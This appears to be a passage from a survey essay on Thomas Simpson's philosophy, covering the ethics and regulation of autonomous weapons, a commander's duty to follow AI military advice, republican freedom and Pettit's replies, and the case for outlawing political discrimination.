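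Leveringhaus worries that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody in a position to spare an enemy out of pity or mercy, as soldiers sometimes do even when they are entitled to kill. He accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, because the enemy has no right to mercy. If he is right, it is not enough for r2 to be slightly lower than r1, and Simpson and Müller do not account for this in their conditions.

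### Regulation or a ban

Simpson and Müller say their conditions are necessary for using robots justly but may not be sufficient. Governments may go to war more readily when robots do the fighting, a fear Simpson had discussed in 2011. Leaders who need fewer soldiers also need less public consent, and soldiers can no longer hinder an unjust war by refusing to fight. Robots may also do too much psychological harm.

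The worry about easier wars is more damaging than they acknowledge, because r1 and r2 measure risk only once a war is under way. Suppose robots halve the danger to A's non-combatants in each war but make B three times as likely to attack. The non-combatants' overall risk then rises by half, which gives them good reason to object to B's owning robots at all. Leveringhaus points out that we can't tell whether a weapon leads to more wars, and that additional wars might be just, but neither point will reassure the people who have to live through those wars.

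Simpson and Müller's slogan is "Regulate; don't ban." Governments should license robots only after thorough testing and inspection. They accept that a ban may be possible, since the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines shows that many states can agree to give up a weapon. They also allow that the law might demand perfect reliability where morality does not, to give everyone involved a reason to be careful. The weak point is the regulator. Officials who approve bridges and drugs answer to the people at risk, but officials who license a military robot would be setting the standard for a weapon that protects their own soldiers and endangers people in another country, who cannot vote them out. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but well-governed states have this conflict of interest too.

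Armies already use such weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that increasingly autonomous systems are widely used in the Russia-Ukraine war, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukrainian modules that let a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Diplomacy has moved more slowly. States were already discussing a ban at the United Nations in 2015, but *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) found that they still had no common definition of the weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel thought existing law sufficient.

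### Advice that looks wrong

A decision-support system is software that recommends courses of action to a human, who decides whether to follow them. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), Simpson argues that keeping a person in charge does less than we think to make such a system less troubling than a robot that kills.

His example comes from Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions than chess. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make it. Fan Hui, a professional player and one of the judges, said afterwards that humans never play it because it is bad. The move proved decisive, and AlphaGo won the match four games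 to one.

Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance". AlphaGo had played far more games against itself than any person could play, and its designers had made it maximise the chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. He finds the same quality in a series of simulated dogfights that an AI won 5–0 against human opposition. It often fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other, a tactic so dangerous that pilots are not allowed to practise it.

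He then imagines a system of this kind in a military headquarters. It recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because tanks are easy to ambush there. Perhaps it has calculated that the enemy's infantry are elsewhere and that only a tank can secure a vital bridge in time, but the commander cannot see the calculation. Her soldiers may die and the operation may fail if she follows bad advice, but she gives up a decisive advantage if she ignores good advice. Training with the system helps her only up to a point, because a real enemy adapts.

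Simpson thinks that her responsibility shrinks in this situation, and he compares her to a sailor operating a ship's missile defences. Existing guns can fire at incoming missiles automatically. He imagines a future version that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, at ranges below 500 metres, and fires only while the sailor holds down a button. The sailor approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. Blaming her for a mistake might suit the navy, but it would be exploitative.

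The commander has more time but, in Simpson's view, little more basis for judging the advice. It contradicts the accepted principles of her profession, so she can consider only the system's general reliability, which is mainly for those who tested and authorised it to judge. If she follows their guidance and the result is bad, any blame falls mainly on them, and there may be no one to blame. Simpson applies the same argument to advice that looks ordinary. He adds that commanders would also lose their claim to praise, and that generals like Napoleon or Patton would disappear.

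Simpson is right about the sailor, but a commander often has hours to decide and a staff to help. They can ask whether the report on the enemy's infantry is an hour old or a week old. They can also see when a plan would destroy a hospital, and a procurement office's approval would not excuse the commander for ordering that. The rules of Go fix its single aim, but in war somebody has to decide how many lives a bridge is worth. Simpson himself says that the choice of what a system should optimise matters far more outside a game. Commanders will keep some of the responsibility for that choice.

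He also says little about wrong advice that looks right. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It scores people using data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. The danger here is that officers accept its recommendations too easily. An officer who knows that whoever authorised the system will take the blame has less reason to check the recommendations.

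### The duty to comply

Simpson's last and boldest claim is that commanders can have a duty to follow an AI system's advice. He argues that they must achieve their objective with as little risk as possible to their troops and to civilians, so they must comply if the advice will help them do this better and their military knows it. Some bioethicists worry about AI in medicine because patients may want a treatment that their doctor can explain, even if it is worse for their health. Simpson answers that patients may make that choice for themselves, but commanders may not make it for soldiers who have to obey them.

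In a note to the same chapter, he says that nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan is less risky than the human alternative. Nobody can know afterwards either, because the army carries out only one of the two. If the duty applied only when a commander knew a particular piece of advice was better, it would never apply. The claim makes sense only if the military can know how well the system does over many decisions. That is possible, just as the effects of mefloquine can be established from thousands of patients, though not from one.

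The overall record can still mislead. Suppose that in 100 exercises the system and the commander agree 90 times and are right each time. In the other ten they disagree, and the commander is right in six and the system in four. The system has been right 94 times, but the commander would be right 96 times if she overruled it whenever they disagreed. Surprising advice falls among these disagreements. To establish a duty to comply, an army would have to show that the system beats its commanders when they disagree, and in conditions like the ones they now face. Simulations can provide some of this evidence because the same battle can be run twice, though Simpson himself questions how well simulated dogfights predict real ones.

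His own theory of trust supports the same conclusion, since it says that you should normally rely on others only as far as the evidence warrants. Without such a record, the commander in his example has no duty to send her tank into the town.

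## Freedom: republican liberty, academic freedom and political discrimination

Simpson thinks it is often reasonable to depend on other people's good character. Republican theorists of freedom, who are unrelated to the American political party, hold that people who have to depend on it are not free. Simpson's main contribution to the subject is an argument that nobody could be free in the sense defined by Philip Pettit, the best known of these theorists.

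### The kind master

Suppose a master lets her slave do whatever he likes. On the liberal view, which equates freedom with the absence of interference, he is free because she never stops him. Republicans disagree, because he acts only with her permission. She could withdraw it at any time, so he has good reason to keep her happy. Republicans call unchecked power to interfere with someone domination, and they hold that you are free only if no one has such power over you, however unlikely they are to use it.

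Interference that you control is not domination. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make him promise to return it only at a day's notice, he interferes with you when he refuses to hand it over tonight, but he does so on your instructions.

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) takes two premises from Pettit. One is that another person's power over you is domination unless something outside that person's will controls it. Kindness isn't enough, and neither is a firm belief that interfering would be wrong, since people can act against their beliefs or abandon them. Without this premise, a slave with a kind master would count as free.

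The other premise concerns the state. The criminal law protects citizens from each other, but a state strong enough to enforce it could dominate them all. Pettit answers that the people control the state. Elections alone would not give the people control if they took place only because the government allowed them, so citizens must also be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution.

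### Three masters and a village well

Citizens have the power to resist only together, since none of them can carry out a revolution alone. They do not form an organised body with a will of its own, as a company or a state does, so they must have this power before anyone has organised anything. Simpson compares them to holiday-makers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. The holiday-makers have the power to save him by forming a human chain, and they have it before anyone has linked arms.

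He then imagines a slave with three kind masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. If people can have power together before they organise, these masters have it over the slave, and only their kindness restrains them. The slave would be wise to ingratiate himself with them, as he would with a single master, so by Pettit's standards they dominate him.

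Simpson argues that everyone who lives among other people, including presidents and generals, is in the same position. He describes a young Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. The man carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. The villagers then all come to reject caste, and he stops thinking about the danger. Only their convictions have changed, and on Pettit's view convictions are not the kind of check that makes him free. Simpson wrote the paper in Ahmedabad, where the memory of anti-Muslim riots made the threat from crowds vivid to him.

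Pettit therefore faces a dilemma. If unorganised people can have power together, the people around you dominate you. If they can't, the citizens have no power over the state, and the state dominates you. Giving everyone an equal say in what a group does would not help, because a gang can attack a member who had an equal say. Social disapproval isn't enough either, because it doesn't stop all thefts or murders, and anyone who adds stronger penalties becomes another person whose will you depend on.

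Simpson's remedy is to drop the demand for external checks. He concludes that people can be free only if enough of their fellow citizens restrain themselves, out of sympathy or moral commitment. Here he agrees with older republicans such as Machiavelli, who thought that liberty needs civic virtue as well as good institutions.

If the self-restraint of the powerful can be enough to make others free, then, awkwardly, a slave whose master is reliably kind seems free. Simpson is sympathetic to critics who say that the slave is wronged by his inferior status rather than by a loss of freedom. That view is defensible, but it gives up the judgment that makes republicanism appealing, which is that even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

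### Which groups have power

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, set out Simpson's argument in ten steps and reject the fifth. That step is the inference that, because the people have power over the government before they organise, unorganised groups in general have power. They accept most of the rest, agreeing that self-restraint does not remove domination and that domination would be inescapable if every possible group had the power Simpson describes.

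Their main example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew what the other wanted and both knew of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society they will probably never find out, because sounding out a neighbour about a mugging is dangerous. So they have no power over her as a pair, and she has no reason to ingratiate herself with them.

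Other groups already meet these conditions. Lovett and Pettit imagine an African-American entering a café full of white customers in a southern state in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one customer orders him out, the rest will back that customer up. The customers dominate him even if nobody says a word. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a "capable" team.

They think that the citizens of a healthy democracy can act as a team against a government that abuses its power. People remember earlier protests, civic groups watch for abuses, and anyone who resists can expect support. But people would condemn someone who tried to turn the public against a random individual. The people can therefore control the state without dominating each citizen.

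This defeats the claim that any two strangers dominate a jogger. Even Simpson's beach example supports Lovett and Pettit, since the holiday-makers can see the swimmer and shout to each other. His example of the three masters is harder for them, because the masters might need only one conversation before they could act together. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may then have reason to fear the masters, but say that they don't dominate him until they are in a position to act together. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the kind master, in which the slave's need to stay in her favour was the sign that he was unfree.

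What keeps the jogger safe also matters. A neighbour who wants to attack her doesn't dare ask the others for help because he expects them to be appalled. Their reaction is an external check on him, but the neighbours as a group are restrained only by their own decency, which is what Simpson said we have to rely on.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the reply more exact with a simple model. Let *v* be how much one person wants to stop another from doing something, and *c* the cost of interfering. The first person will interfere if *v* is greater than *c*. If holding someone captive carries a long prison sentence, *c* is so high that only a deranged person would do it, and Ingham and Lovett think we can usually ignore that possibility. For a group to have power, it must also be true that its members would coordinate if each cared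 enough about the aim. Most groups fail this test because collective action is difficult.

The model makes republican freedom achievable by disregarding some of the desires that people might have. Republicans then have to say which changes in desire are too remote to matter, and why the possibility of a kind master turning cruel still does. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2024) argues that no theory can require protection against every attitude other people might take. Republican freedom may be possible if it requires less, but he thinks republicans have not specified how much protection they want clearly enough to tell whether it is.

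Pettit also believes that freedom would require a state even if everyone were morally perfect. *Domination and enforcement* argues that Lovett and Pettit's reply does not save this claim, even if it saves the ideal of republican freedom. A state could improve on a stateless society of well-meaning people only by giving individuals control over others that did not depend on anyone's willingness to cooperate, and no state can do that.

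Simpson replied to Lovett and Pettit in a 2019 article, listed on his University of Oxford profile as *Freedom and Trust*. His 2017 argument already implies a link between the two subjects. If you are free partly because your neighbours restrain themselves, you have to trust them, and on his account of trust this is reasonable where norms of trustworthiness are well established. The healthy society in which Lovett and Pettit's jogger runs without fear looks much like such a place. The two sides could agree about nearly everything that happens in the park where she runs and still disagree about whether her safety counts as control over her neighbours or trust in them.

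### Academic freedom

In a 2020 Policy Exchange report on academic freedom, Simpson, Adekoya and Kaufmann called for a director for academic freedom at the Office for Students, England's university regulator. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 created a similar post. The Act also protects academics from losing their jobs or chances of promotion for questioning received wisdom or voicing unpopular opinions within the law. Its main duties on universities took effect in August 2025.

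Simpson's research project on conservatism has been called both "International Perspectives on Conservatism" and "Learning from the Right". His own politics can't be inferred from the project's subject, and when he argued that people of every occupation need protection for their political views, his main example was a woman on the left.

### Should the law protect political belief?

Discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of protected characteristics, such as race or religion. In *Should Political Discrimination be Unlawful?*, Simpson (2025) proposes adding political affiliation and declared political belief to the list. The protection would apply wherever discrimination law already does, which usually includes employment, education, and the sale of goods and services. He finds the idea commonsensical but reports that most of his colleagues are unsympathetic to it. The longest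 earlier discussion he could find was two paragraphs long.

Discrimination law protects some choices as well as unchosen traits, though many people assume otherwise. Simpson points out that five of the nine characteristics in the UK's Equality Act 2010, including marriage, pregnancy and religion, fit better under choice. It is difficult to say which choices deserve protection, because a law that protected every choice that matters deeply to someone would have to cover tattooing and Dungeons and Dragons. Simpson follows the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, who holds that discrimination law exists to let people make decisions without having to weigh the social disadvantages of a trait. Each trait needs its own justification for protection, and Simpson bases the one for political belief on democracy.

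His example is Simona, who works in finance and wants higher taxes on top earners. The Equality Party agrees with her, but many of her colleagues think its members are driven by envy and spite. Hundreds of almost equally qualified people may compete for a job in her field, so one doubtful member of a hiring committee can sink an application. She is legally free to join the party or go on a march, but she cannot do so and also pursue her career unhindered.

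Simpson counts this as a loss of freedom, using Matthew Kramer's idea that freedom consists of the sets of options a person can take up together. Once a road has a toll, someone with only £10 may still be able to drive along it or buy a fish and chip supper, but not both.

Voters can hide their choice in a secret ballot, but they can't campaign or persuade anyone in secret. If enough people feared for their careers, a small group of open partisans would take part in politics while most people watched in silence. Or society might split into hostile camps that employed and traded with their own side. Simpson concludes that, since every citizen has an equal right to take part in governing, the law must stop other people from penalizing them in this way for doing so.

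He prefers this democratic argument to a liberal one that would treat political commitments like religious ones. The liberal argument would cover only people whose politics shape their whole outlook, and UK law already does something similar. Since a 2009 case, courts have protected some philosophical beliefs but not support for a political party. They also exclude opinions based on current evidence. If Simona would change her mind on learning that higher rates brought in less revenue, her view would not qualify, so the law gives less protection to people who are open to evidence.

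Some legal theorists think a new law must address a widespread harm, and Simpson thinks political discrimination is now widespread enough to qualify. He cites a study by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood that used American data from 2012–13 and found that partisan bias was as strong as racial bias. Later work found that people in the United States, the UK, Belgium and Spain discriminated more against political opponents than against other religious or ethnic groups. These results measure how willing people are to discriminate, and Simpson admits it is hard to estimate how often they do so at work.

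Simpson doesn't think his case depends on the numbers. We would not repeal the law against murder if murder became very rare, and he argues that citizens should enjoy their political freedoms securely, with the law as a backstop. This is surprisingly close to Pettit's view. Simona is worse off because her colleagues could penalise her, even if none has yet. Simpson can explain her loss without republicanism, because her risk is substantial and he counts expected costs as restrictions on freedom. That explanation is much weaker when the risk is tiny, and his appeal to security then resembles the republican demand for protection against people who probably mean no harm. He now relies on external checks more than his 2017 argument would lead you to expect, though the two positions are consistent, because he said then that freedom needs civic virtue but did not say that virtue was sufficient.

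### Exemptions and objections

Simpson would allow many exemptions. Political parties could still choose members who agree with them, and some jobs would still require neutrality. A charity could require staff to support an ethos that happens to appeal mostly to one side, if this was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. The law would not apply to friendships, and it would not allow a libertarian to refuse to pay inheritance tax on grounds of conscience.

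Simpson replies at most length to the objection that discrimination law exists to break down structural inequality, in which one group dominates another across many areas of life. The political theorist Cécile Laborde holds a view of this kind. Supporters of a political party are not usually oppressed in the way that racial minorities have been, so on her view the law would generally have no reason to protect them.

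Simpson answers that this would also remove protections that nearly everyone accepts. Laws against age discrimination do not protect a permanent underclass, since everyone old was once young. Two religious groups of equal power might each refuse to hire the other's members, and both would need protection, though neither dominates. He suggests Lebanon and Switzerland as possible real cases. The religious example is convincing and shows that discrimination law can have purposes besides correcting inequality. Whether political belief should be a protected characteristic then depends on the democratic argument.

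That argument is weakest on enforcement. The harm Simona fears comes from informal networks, remarks at the water cooler and a committee member's unspoken dislike, and she would struggle to prove any of it in court. Simpson hopes that a law might also help create a social norm against partisan hostility, but he presents this as a question for research. Researchers could study Germany, France, South Africa, New Zealand and Northern Ireland, among others, which already enforce provisions of this kind.

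His treatment of extremists carries a more serious danger. He agrees that the law should not protect fascists, and suggests that legislatures could either set out principles for the courts or let the government proscribe movements, as many do with terrorist groups. In a bitterly polarised country, where he thinks people most need protection, a government could use that power to strip its opponents of legal protection. Leaving the decision to the courts would be slower and less predictable, but would fit his argument much better.
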